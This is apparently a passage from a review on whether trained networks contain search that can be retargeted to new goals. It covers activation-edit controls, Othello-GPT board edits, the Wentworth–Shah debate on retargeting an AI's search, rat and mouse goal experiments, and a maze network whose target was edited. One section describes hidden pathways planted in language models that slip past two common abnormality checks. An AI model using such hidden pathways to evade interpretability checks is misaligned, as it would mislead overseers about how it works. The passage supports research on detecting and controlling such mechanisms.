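An edit that produces abnormal activations may be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input *h* by weights *W*, and the edit adds a vector *v* for which *Wv* = 0, then *W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* and the layer's output doesn't change. Grant and colleagues call other cases "pernicious", including those in which abnormal activations switch on a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. The network may then give the answer the researcher hoped for without using its usual method.

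Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways, designed to stay inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, in four language models, then switched the pathways off to see which edits had relied on them. One task was to choose between "he" and "she". For three of the four kinds of pathway, 81–100% of the edits that were found by training and gave the desired pronoun relied mainly on a planted pathway. Two common measures of how far the edited activations were from normal did not help detect this reliance. On this task, the edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal than the other successful ones.

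The problem seems rarer in models without planted pathways. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on later units being outside their normal range, but in Qwen2.5-7B the figure was about 30% for one type of edit on a grammar task. Checking for units outside their normal range can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its range and only the combination is unusual.

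A failure after an out-of-range edit may therefore mean only that the edit broke the network. Davis and colleagues saw something similar in their chess network, which normally gives legal moves 99.7% of its probability. When they added activations from a few moves later in the same game, moves legal in the original position got only 55%, and moves legal in the later position got 62%. Yet the network seems able to use an edited board, because when they used a probe to remove a single piece, with an edit of the same strength, moves legal on the new board got 89%.

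Success after an out-of-range edit is more impressive, provided the task is hard. A damaged network can easily pick the right one of two pronouns, but it is much less likely to make ten correct turns in a row. It also can't have memorised those turns for a state it was never in.

### Impossible boards in Othello-GPT

A well-known example is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

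In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million random legal Othello games. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not board positions. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

To test whether the network had memorised games, the team trained another copy without games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. But the team noted that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so some boards in the test games may not have been new.

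Their edits provided a stricter test. The team trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Without changing the list of moves, they then adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc, for example from white to black. They did this for 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. If the edited board had *N* legal moves, they compared these with the network's top *N* predictions and counted the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed.

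| Average errors per board | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Both lists contain *N* moves, so each illegal move in the predictions takes the place of a legal one and counts as two errors. An average of 0.06 therefore means about one wrong move for every 33 impossible boards. The network can't have memorised what to play on these boards, because no training game could have reached them.

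Parts of the boards may still have been familiar. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines of discs running out from its square, and every line on an impossible board can be ordinary. A network that had learned many small rules about such lines could handle the whole board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) reports signs of such shortcuts in the same network. Late in a game, the network often computed the legal moves before the layer where probes could first read the whole board correctly.

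They also found a simpler way to edit the board. The network encodes a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Adding a vector for one of these options at each layer cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the probes and also found the strongest evidence for this encoding of the board.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the network gives illegal moves no more than about 7% of its total probability at any point in the game. They also report Vafa and colleagues' finding that a version trained on championship games instead of random ones sometimes predicts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. The success with random games may therefore not carry over to networks trained on other data.

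The Othello-GPT experiments edit the network's representation of the board, not its goal. The network learned to continue random legal games, not to win them, so it has no goal for a researcher to replace. Chalmers treats its activations as a model of the board, and on that reading, editing them changes a belief. The experiments show that a network can respond sensibly to an edited board that no legal game could have produced, but they don't test whether it can find a route to a new goal.

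### Controls

Davis and colleagues ran the random-vector control that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban on a chess network. When they used their probe to remove the piece that the network was about to move, the network's top choice stayed the same only 0.05% of the time, compared with 98.75% for random vectors of the same length.

Random vectors are a weak control, however. The chess network's activations at each layer have 768 dimensions, and in so many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular one. Typically only about 1/√768 of a random vector's length, or 3.6%, lies along the direction being tested. A stricter control would use a vector that represents something else in the network, such as the same probe's vector for a different square.

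The researcher should also use the same method and strength to write in the goal the network already has. This shouldn't change the agent's route. If the agent starts to take wrong turns, the edit is damaging the network, and that damage could also explain wrong turns after a real change of goal.

Where the edit goes matters too, because an edit close to the output may set the next move directly. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks that had learned more than one version of Othello, and used a rotation to convert activations from one version to another. When the rotation was applied at any of layers 1 to 7, the later layers continued in the new version and performed almost as well as usual. At layer 8, the last before the output, it worked well for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on. If a goal edit works only in the last layer, it may just be raising the probability of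 "left" or "right".

Editing one earlier layer can be too weak. Li and colleagues got their best results by editing five layers in a row. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that the activations for earlier moves in the list remain unedited, so the old information leaks back into later layers. A researcher should therefore try the edit at several depths, and in places where a probe finds no trace of the goal. If editing those places redirects the agent just as well, the supposed goal representation probably isn't what determines its behavior.

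The researcher should also choose the edit's strength before scoring it. Davis and colleagues chose theirs by trial, because weaker edits had little or no effect and edits more than ten times as strong produced nonsense. But trying several strengths on each maze and reporting the best result makes a lucky success more likely. If a meaningless edit produces the desired route 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 83% of the time. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the strength on one set of mazes and score the edit on another.

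## Can a system that searches still fail the test?

A network can search for a route before every move and still fail to reach a new goal. Examining every possibility takes too long, so a practical search relies on shortcuts, and shortcuts learned for one goal can steer the search away from another. In 2022 two AI safety researchers, John Wentworth and Rohin Shah, disagreed about how serious this problem would be in trained networks. Their argument began with a proposal to make AI systems safe by editing their goals.

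### Just Retarget the Search

Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), subtitled "Just Retarget the Search", describes how researchers could give an advanced AI a goal of their choice if they understood its internal workings well enough. The plan rests on two assumptions.

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) gives the example of a gas in a box. The molecules collide so chaotically that soon only a few quantities, such as the total energy and the number of molecules, help predict the gas's behaviour. A human and a superintelligence would therefore both use them. If the hypothesis also holds for concepts such as human values or what a user intends, an AI will contain a representation of something people would want it to pursue.

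The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI that can look for ways to reach any target it is given. Researchers would then find this process and the representation of the goal they want, and make that representation the target of the search.

The last step, editing the goal, works only if some part of the network can take a new target and work out how to reach it. The ring agent with six memorised pairs has no such part. The edit may also fail if the natural abstraction hypothesis does not hold, because the network may then have no suitable representation of the new target to write in, as with the teapot in the maze.

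Wentworth thought researchers would probably have to compose the target in the network's internal language rather than find it ready-made, and that some targets might be hard to express that way. They would also have to repeat the edit during training, while the search was only partly formed. Wentworth didn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The method is attractive because it would entirely remove the problem of an AI ending up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it for.

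### Why changing the goal may not be enough

Shah replied in the comments that the AI systems that matter most probably won't contain such a search process. Shah argued that saying they will is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and that the evidence for it is weak. Search also takes a lot of computation. A network that can do 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then most of the work is generating plans worth comparing, and a new goal doesn't necessarily change how the network generates them.

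A system that searches can still fail the test if it rarely generates a plan that suits the new goal. For example, an agent might start at 0 on a number line and always be rewarded in training for reaching +10. It generates ten plans of ten steps each, and after training each step goes right with a probability of 90%. About 99% of the time, at least one of the ten plans goes directly to +10. If a researcher changes the goal to −4, the agent still chooses between plans by how well their consequences serve the goal, as a planner should, but the chance that any of the ten begins with four steps to the left is about one in a thousand.

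Wentworth objected that a system can search without generating guesses and checking them. A*, a standard search method, decides where to look next by estimating the remaining distance to the goal. Shah answered that A* has the same weakness, because whoever changes its goal must also change its estimate.

### A search that looks the wrong way first

A* keeps a list of positions that it could examine next. For each position *n*, it adds the cost of getting there, *g*(*n*), to an estimate of the cost still to come, *h*(*n*):

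*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

It examines the position with the lowest total. If that position is the goal, the search ends. Otherwise, it adds that position's neighbours to the list. The estimate *h* is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that guides a search.

Suppose the number line runs from −10 to 10 and each step costs 1. For the trained goal of +10, the right estimate is *h*(*n*) = 10 − *n*. When the goal moves to −4, the right estimate becomes the distance to −4, which is |*n* + 4|. The totals for some of the positions are:

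| Position | Cost so far | Total with the old estimate | Total with the right estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| +1 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| +10 | 10 | 10 | 24 |
| −1 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| −4 | 4 | 18 | 4 |

With the old estimate, every position from 0 to +10 has a total of 10, because each step to the right adds one to the cost so far and subtracts one from the estimate. The search therefore examines all 11 of these positions before it tries −1, −2, −3 and −4, for 15 positions in all. With the right estimate, it examines only 5, from 0 straight to −4. With no estimate, it would spread evenly in both directions and find −4 at the eighth or ninth position, so the old estimate makes the search longer here than having no estimate.

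If the agent can examine only 12 positions before it has to move, it gets no further than −1 using the old estimate, and it fails the test. Networks have a similar limit because they compute each move with a fixed number of layers, although some can carry unfinished work over to the next move.

Without a limit, the same agent would pass, even in a maze with several routes. The exact distance to the old goal never changes by more than the length of a step between neighbouring positions. With such an estimate, A* finds the shortest route to each position it examines, whatever the goal is. So the old estimate slows the search but doesn't lengthen the route, and the agent fails only if it runs out of time.

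More search time does not always help, however. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (2026) tested a planner that repeatedly samples and improves sequences of actions, using a learned model of its surroundings to predict their results. On every task, two rounds of improvement aimed at an intermediate target did better than thirty rounds aimed at the final goal. The planner was searching with the right final goal, but measuring progress against that distant goal guided the search badly.

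### A chess program that collects pawns

Another commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with heuristics for judging whether a move is likely to win the game. Suppose someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible. (No player can have more than the eight they start with, so the sensible version of this goal is to keep as many as possible.)

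The search would still work, but the heuristics would steer it towards the wrong moves. They might favour sacrificing pawns for an attack, or promoting a pawn to a queen, which helps to win but removes a pawn from the board. The program's tables of solved endgames would be useless because they were computed for winning. Someone would have to compute new tables, and finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process.

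The commenter argued that training will usually favour specialised methods because they can be enormously faster, and compared random sorting with quicksort, a standard sorting method. Shuffling 20 cards at random until they are in order takes more than 10¹⁸ shuffles on average, while quicksort needs about 70 comparisons. But the example also helps Wentworth's case, because quicksort is both fast and retargetable. It exploits the structure of sorting problems in general, and a programmer can make it sort from high to low by just reversing the comparison.

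Others replied that an AI able to handle many kinds of task must already be fairly easy to retarget, and that it could pursue a new goal well enough without matching its skill at the old one. If the researcher compares the route only with the best one available, a system that searches and has taken on the new goal, but pursues it less skilfully, may seem to fail the test.

### Heuristics that work for any goal

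Wentworth replied to Shah that a search process can produce its own heuristics. One way is relaxation, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints and using the solution to the easier problem as an estimate. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which can guide a search between any two points.

On the number line, the relaxed estimate is |*n* − *goal*|, which is 10 − *n* for a goal of +10 and |*n* + 4| for a goal of −4. After an edit changes the goal from +10 to −4, a network that calculates the estimate from its goal representation will search in the right direction, while one that has stored the values of 10 − *n* will search in the wrong direction. Both networks search, and they behave identically as long as the goal is +10.

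A relaxed heuristic that ignores walls will lead the search into dead ends that point towards the target. Shah expected heuristics to become far more specialised than today's as systems became more powerful. Wentworth replied that heuristics often depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze with two halves joined by one corridor, for example, it helps to know about the corridor whenever the start and the target are in different halves.

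Shah then described two systems that Wentworth might have in mind. In one, the whole system is an A* search with a single goal. Since that goal never changes in training, Shah saw no reason training wouldn't build in heuristics that serve only that goal. In the other, A* is a tool that a larger system uses on one problem after another. The search can take new targets, but the larger system chooses them, and it is unclear how a researcher would edit the part that chooses them.

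Wentworth meant something closer to the larger system, in which the search calls itself on smaller problems. For instance, an agent searching for a way through a locked door starts a second search for the key. The search process must accept both targets, even if training only rewarded the agent for reaching what lay beyond the door. Training can therefore favour a retargetable search even when the final goal is always the same. The researcher would edit only the outermost search and leave it free to set its own subproblems. Editing the search for the key instead might send the agent to the wrong place once, after which it would continue towards its old goal.

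Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was possible, and pointed to the range of tasks a colleague had taken on at work, from finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice to shipping books abroad by Christmas, but added that most people rarely use this ability and act mostly on stored answers.

By the end of the exchange, Shah agreed that a trained network could plausibly contain a search that calls itself, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting it should fail. Shah also accepted that the argument about how much computation search requires didn't clearly apply to this kind of search. But Shah still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training tasks, with search playing a minor part, and suspected that a more detailed design would reveal further problems.

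### Would training produce such a search?

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) gives more detailed reasons to doubt that training produces networks that search. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps. A short program that searches for good actions can replace a long list of them, but Vendrov points out that this saving matters less when computation is limited. Searching takes computation and memory that the network could have used for a better policy, so training may instead produce a loose collection of heuristics.

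Wentworth addressed this objection in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), arguing that many ways of speeding up a search, such as reusing earlier results, work for a wide range of problems. Vendrov agreed that relaxation was a strong reason to expect something like A* in trained networks, and thought search on subproblems was an even stronger reason, but only in recurrent networks, which feed their internal state back in and so can repeat a computation. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent, which appears to have learned to search, is recurrent. Most language models are not, though a model that writes out its reasoning can use what it has written in later steps.

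The dispute resumed when Wentworth's update at the end of 2025 again included retargeting the search. One commenter accepted that, with enough neuroscience, someone might be able to edit a person's brain to make them work on a chosen maths problem for ten minutes, but denied that a mind has a single slot for its ultimate goal. Afterwards, the person's habits, principles and other drives would take over again. Another commenter replied that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and make plans nearly as good as their real ones. An edit might start that process and keep it from stopping.

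The first commenter then imagined that someone had edited a mathematician to work on one problem, alone on an island for 50 years. Solving it would require asking open-ended questions, and the mathematician would eventually ask why they were working on it at all. An edit that prevented this question might also prevent them from doing good mathematics. After several hours of thought, the commenter was somewhat more hopeful about retargeting a person towards a well-defined research problem, though perhaps nine-tenths of the person's effort would be lost.

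A goal edit in a maze is closer to the ten-minute case. It could show that a network has a search that can be given a new target for one trip, but not that the network as a whole would keep pursuing any goal a researcher wrote in.

### What a failure shows

If an edited agent doesn't reach its new goal, and the controls show that the edit didn't just damage the network, the researcher can conclude that there is no retargetable planning at the place they edited, or at least none that works within the network's usual limits. The agent might have no search at all, a search that serves only its old goal, or a retargetable search that takes its target from somewhere else. The last possibility is hard to rule out because, as *Searching for Search* (2022) points out, researchers know little about what kinds of algorithm networks learn, and there are many more kinds of search than the usual examples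 suggest.

Specialised search is also easy to mistake for habit. On the number line, the agent with the old estimate and a limit of 12 positions reaches every target from +1 to +10 because it passes them on the way to its old goal. It also reaches −1, the twelfth position it examines, but fails at −2 and beyond. An agent that has only learned to step right reaches the same targets except −1.

Editing the heuristic as well as the goal would not solve the problem, because the researcher's edit would then supply the route. If a researcher replaced 10 − *n* with |*n* + 4| throughout the network, the agent would reach −4, but it could do so without any search, by always stepping to the neighbour with the lower estimate.

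Closing a door without changing the goal, as in the second version of the ring test, is more useful. If room 2 is still the goal and the door between rooms 1 and 2 is shut, an agent using memorised pairs or an old stored map goes clockwise to the closed door. An agent whose search is specialised to room 2 can still find the long way round if it can examine all eight rooms before it moves. If an agent goes anticlockwise at once, and training never included that closed door, it has probably planned a route to its old goal, even if every attempt to give it a new goal has failed.

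## Have animals been given goals they were never rewarded for?

Psychologists tried to distinguish planning from habit in rats long before anyone tried it with neural networks. They can't write a destination into a rat's brain, but they can change how much the rat wants something, or which place it connects with reward, without letting it practise a response to the change. After such changes, rats and mice have done things that no past reward had taught them, although none of the experiments below required them to find a way round an obstacle.

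### Spoiling the food

In the standard test, researchers take a goal away from an animal. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one of two foods, sugar pellets or grain pellets, and gave them the other whether or not they pressed. They then removed the lever and made some of the rats ill after eating the food they had pressed for, until the rats refused to eat it. They made the remaining rats ill after eating the other food. Finally, they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

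The rats that had turned against the earned food pressed less than the rats that had turned against the free food. This happened in two experiments, one that gave the two foods on separate days and one that alternated them within each session. Illness alone can't explain the difference because both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The absence of food in the final test is important because, if pressing had still delivered pellets, each disgusting pellet could have taught the rat to stop, and even a rat acting purely from habit would have slowed down. Without food, as Perez and Dickinson (2019) point out in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, any difference has to come from what the rats already knew. A stored goal-action pair wouldn't produce a difference, because training had only ever strengthened pressing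 and the illness happened away from the lever. The rat has to combine two facts it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. Perez and Dickinson call behaviour goal-directed when it depends on combining a belief about what an action causes with a desire for the result.

In this test, however, the rat only has to look one step ahead, and only the value of the food has changed. A rat using a stored map, such as the successor representation, would therefore pass as easily as one that plans.

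Another possible explanation requires the rat to know even less. Animals often come to like or dislike a signal according to what it predicts, which psychologists call Pavlovian learning. If the lever had become attractive because it went with food, it would stop being attractive when the food became disgusting. The rat would then spend less time at the lever and press it less, without knowing that pressing had ever caused anything.

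Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found signs of both processes. They taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. Immediately after one session in which this earned sugar water, they gave half the rats an injection that made them ill. The others got the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test the next day without any reward, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

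A rat that worked backwards from the spoiled reward would have cut down on both actions. In a second experiment, every rat became ill immediately, and half of them tasted the sugar water again before the test. These rats performed the first action less than the others did, but they didn't perform the second action any less. Balleine and colleagues conclude that Pavlovian learning influences the action closest to the reward, while earlier actions depend on a value that the rat has to learn by tasting. This limits what devaluation can reveal about new goals, because a rat that has to taste a reward before changing how hard it works for it can't be working out the reward's value in advance.

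### When practice removes the effect

With enough practice, rats may keep pressing a lever for food they would refuse to eat. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021), a review of one laboratory's work, reports that this happens after about 360 rewarded presses when rats can press freely for a long session. The usual interpretation is that the rat has stored the response and no longer considers its goal.

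The number of rewarded presses doesn't by itself determine whether pressing becomes a habit. Bouton's team trained other rats to press only while a 30-second tone was playing. After 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, spoiling the food still reduced their pressing. About half of the tones had passed without any food. When rats could earn food during every tone, they formed a habit, even with the same total number of rewards. Bouton suggests that rats stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

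Dickinson had offered a different explanation in 1985. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences getting more food when it presses more. This also helps explain why several earlier devaluation experiments found no effect. In those experiments, rats got food for the first press after a varying delay, so pressing faster earned them little extra, whereas Adams and Dickinson gave every press the same chance of producing food.

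A rat that fails the devaluation test may still know what pressing leads to, because practice seems to suppress that knowledge rather than erase it. In one of Bouton's experiments, well-trained rats kept pressing as much as before when their food had been spoiled, but others with the same training pressed less if they had unexpectedly eaten a different food just before the test. Moving rats to a different chamber could have the same effect.

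Animals can also fail after little practice. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats changed their behavior when their food was spoiled after 16 training sessions, but not after two, eight or 31.

### Wanting salt for the first time

Giving an animal a goal is harder than taking one away. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, came close to giving rats a new goal by making them need something they had only ever found disgusting.

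The experiment used 12 rats and three metal levers. When one lever slid out of the wall with a sound, a tube squirted salty water into the rat's mouth. The water had about three times as much table salt as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by neither. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the wall opposite it.

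After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that produce the same brain signals as a severe shortage of salt. The rats had never been in this state before. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without salty water. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it within a few seconds. They stayed within 8 cm of it and pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the other two levers didn't change.

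The rats can't have learned their attraction to the lever from reward, because it appeared before they had tasted salt while they needed it. When they did taste it later that day, they showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any earlier day. Much of the attraction disappeared once their salt levels had returned to normal, although they hadn't tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

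Like the dish in the maze, salt was familiar but had never been a goal. It is a harder test than the dish because the rats had good reason to avoid it, so a stored value for the lever would have been strongly negative. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, and not just how bad it was.

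Robinson and Berridge describe the reversal with a formula that adds log κ to the lever's learned value *r*, where κ represents the current state of the brain. In the usual state κ = 1, so log κ = 0 and the learned value doesn't change. Suppose *r* is −3 and the need for salt raises κ to 100. The lever's value becomes −3 + 4.6 = 1.6, and the rat approaches. Adding the same 4.6 to every lever's value would have made the third lever attractive too, so the rat has to know which lever goes with salt, but it doesn't have to compare courses of action.

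Approaching the lever also wasn't a way to get salt. Dayan and Berridge note that the lever wasn't salty and that pressing it had never produced any. They also describe a much simpler mechanism than planning, Pavlov's idea of stimulus substitution. The lever activates some of the brain regions that respond to the taste of salt, so the rat treats the lever partly as if it were salt and finds it attractive when salt becomes attractive.

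Rats are probably born with an attraction to salt when they are short of it, so they don't have to learn it through rewards. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats tasted salt under normal conditions, brain cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, became less active than usual. In rats short of salt, the same taste produced large bursts of activity in these cells.

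Evidence that rats will work for salt under these conditions is mixed. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which rats newly short of salt pressed more on a lever previously paired with it. In other experiments they cite, rats did not act to earn salt until they had tasted it while short of it.

The injection changed a bodily need but not the rat's knowledge of the levers. It gave the rat a target that had never been rewarding, but the target was in plain view in a small chamber, so the rat only had to walk up to it.

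### A reward delivered during sleep

The closest equivalent to editing an animal's goal uses place cells, which are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region. Each cell fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place, called the cell's place field. Some fire again while the animal sleeps, and *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (2018) explains that cells active during recent exploration are the most likely to do so.

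In *Explicit memory creation during sleep demonstrates a causal role of place cells in navigation* (2015), De Lavilléon and colleagues used this activity to reward a mouse for a place while it was somewhere else. They first let the mouse explore an open arena and found a cell with a single clear place field. The mouse then slept in its home cage for an hour. Whenever the chosen cell fired strongly enough to be detected, a computer stimulated a bundle of nerve fibres within two milliseconds. This stimulation is rewarding, since awake mice repeatedly poke their noses into a hole to get it. The sleeping mice received an average of nearly 600 bursts of stimulation each, which didn't wake them.

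The researchers compared four one-minute trials before the sleep with four after it. After the sleep, the mice spent four to five times as long in the cell's place field and reached it sooner. The first trial began on the opposite side of the arena and later ones began at other points around the edge, so a single memorised sequence of movements wouldn't have worked. A separate group of five mice, which received the stimulation while awake and in the place field, showed a similarly large increase.

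The sleep result comes from only five mice, and the researchers knew which condition they were analysing. All five changed in the same direction, which gives P = 0.043 by the approximation the team used, but an exact two-sided test gives 1/16, or about 0.06. A comparison with random exploration is more convincing. Four of the five mice spent longer in the place field than 95% of sets of trials simulated from how mice explored before any learning, and the fifth was at the 93rd percentile. The stimulation was not rewarding for two further mice, and they developed no preference for the place.

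The evidence that the mice headed straight there is weaker. The team excluded trials in which a mouse stayed near its starting point, and these were more common after the sleep (about 1.7 per mouse, compared with 0.3 before). Excluding them may have made the mice look quicker to set off. The effect was also clear only in the first two trials, perhaps because the mice found no reward when they arrived.

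### Was it a new goal, and did the mouse plan?

The place meets the definition of a novel goal, because no mouse had been rewarded for going there before the sleep. The manipulation is not quite a goal edit, though, because it took an hour of training. The training changed the link between a place and a reward, so the mouse may have wanted the same reward as before and formed a false memory of where to find it. De Lavilléon and colleagues describe the result as an artificial memory, which is closer to a changed belief than to a changed desire. The salt experiment instead changed what the rat wanted without changing what it knew about the levers.

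A later experiment, *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), gives further evidence that behaviour depends on place cells. A goal edit can't work without that dependence, but we can infer little from it about how the mouse chooses a path.

De Lavilléon and colleagues argue that the mice were goal-directed, meaning they acted on explicit knowledge of what their actions would lead to. But the arena had no walls between the mouse and the place, so a mouse could use the surrounding landmarks to recognise the direction of the place and run towards it without planning. A mouse that planned would take the same path. Unlike Pereira and colleagues' mazes, the arena had no junctions where the two strategies would lead to different choices.

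Even when an animal takes an unfamiliar direct path to a goal, its hippocampus may not have planned it. In some tasks, place cells in the hippocampus fire in a sequence that matches the path an animal is about to take, which looks like planning. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) tested whether animals need these sequences by using a drug to silence much of the hippocampus. The animals still took new direct paths to a goal almost as well as before, although the same dose severely impaired their memory in another task.

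The mouse may also have learned a way to the place while it slept. More than a third of the bursts in deep sleep came during brief ripples of hippocampal activity, which took up only 1.4% of total sleep time. Place cells often replay past journeys during such ripples. If the mouse's brain replayed a journey to the place and a reward followed, the brain could have raised the stored value of positions along the way, much as Russek and colleagues' simulated agent updated its predictions by replaying remembered moves. Once awake, the mouse would only have to move towards positions with higher values.

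A maze with walls would make the experiment a better test of planning. Suppose the mouse already knew a maze in which the place field lay just behind a wall, and the shortest route there first led away from it. If the mouse took that route on its first trial after the sleep, it would not simply be running towards the place. To check whether it was following values stored during sleep, the researchers could close a door on that route after the mouse woke up, as in the ring test.

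## Could a maze-solving network be redirected?

In the maze experiment, unlike the one on sleeping mice, walls stood between the agent and its target, and researchers could set a destination without any training. In 2023 Mini and colleagues changed one of the network's activations, and the mouse often walked to the matching part of the maze. The edit worked best for targets near the route the mouse would have taken anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the network had worked out a route to a new place.

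### Where the mouse goes without an edit

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the network. For version *n*, the cheese lay somewhere in the top-right *n*-by-*n* squares of each maze. Mini and colleagues mainly studied version 5, which has 15 convolutional layers. Each activation in these layers depends only on nearby activations in the layer before. The mouse always starts at the bottom left, and the mazes range from 3 by 3 squares to 25 by 25. In a 13-by-13 maze, the top-right patch covers 25 of the 169 squares, so about 85% never brought a reward.

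To see what the mouse does when the cheese can be anywhere, the team ran it through 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the patch and the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The two routes split at a fork they call the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes.

Three distances predicted whether the mouse would go for the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. The greater each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to go for the cheese. The distance to the corner mattered most, since removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze the mouse made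 a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and in another it wouldn't go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start.

A planner trying to reach the cheese quickly would consider the number of steps and ignore the straight-line distance. The mouse seems to respond to both, but their effects are hard to separate because they usually rise together (their correlation is 0.89). In one pair of mazes, the team lengthened the walk to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to go for it. More steps also made the mouse less likely to go for the cheese in all 13 versions of the network that the team compared, whereas a greater straight-line distance from the decision square did so in only nine. So the walls between the mouse and the cheese have some effect on the network's choices.

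The comparison left out versions 1 and 2 because they never pursued cheese outside the top-right region. The cheese's position had hardly varied during their training. A network may need training with its target in varied places before it learns to track it.

### Where the network registers the cheese

Researchers call each of the network's grids a channel. Channel 55 is one of the eleven that track the cheese. Its activations are usually around 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere. When the team moved the cheese in the picture, the positive patch moved with it.

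Halfway through the network, information about the cheese has not yet spread across the whole maze. Even cheese in the middle of the picture can affect only 100 of the 256 positions in each channel. Channel 55 can therefore mark a destination but can't contain a complete route across a large maze. Seven more convolutional layers follow, and then the final layers combine information from the whole picture. After an edit to channel 55, these later layers still have to compute the turns.

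To check that behaviour depends on these channels, the team replaced all eleven with the same channels from a different maze. They did this in 200 mazes and recorded whether the mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed. The move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the cheese's position, but they must also carry something else, since the move sometimes changed even when the cheese's position didn't.

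The 40% is more impressive than it sounds, because a perfect result would be below 100%. If the mouse was already heading for the corner, new information about the cheese often gives it no reason to turn. The real cheese also remained in the image, where other parts of the network could detect it.

A second test, on 30 mazes, gave weaker results. The team averaged the change in the mouse's action probabilities over every open square. Replacing the eleven channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese in the other maze could be anywhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The mouse has no real choice at most squares, which keeps all these averages low. But if the eleven channels carried only the cheese's position, the 0.88% figure should have been close to zero.

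### Changing one activation

For the goal edit, the team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and let the network finish its computation as usual. The channel's 16-by-16 grid represents a picture of 25 by 25 squares, so the edit marks a patch of the maze about one and a half squares wide and tall rather than an exact square.

In some mazes the mouse walked past the real cheese to the marked patch. In others it ignored the mark and went to the top-right corner, and sometimes its most likely route didn't change.

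The value 5.5 is about nine times the channel's usual peak. The team chose it by trying different values on one maze, and used a high one because it worked better. An activation so far outside its normal range could redirect the mouse through a pathway that the network never normally uses. That explanation is less likely because a gentler edit, which set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0, redirected the mouse slightly more easily than the single large one.

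The original activation at the real cheese might also have kept the mouse from reaching the target. To remove it, the team set all of channel 55 to −0.2, except for the high value at the target. This made the real cheese slightly less attractive but otherwise had much the same effect as changing one activation.

### What a score of 0.647 means

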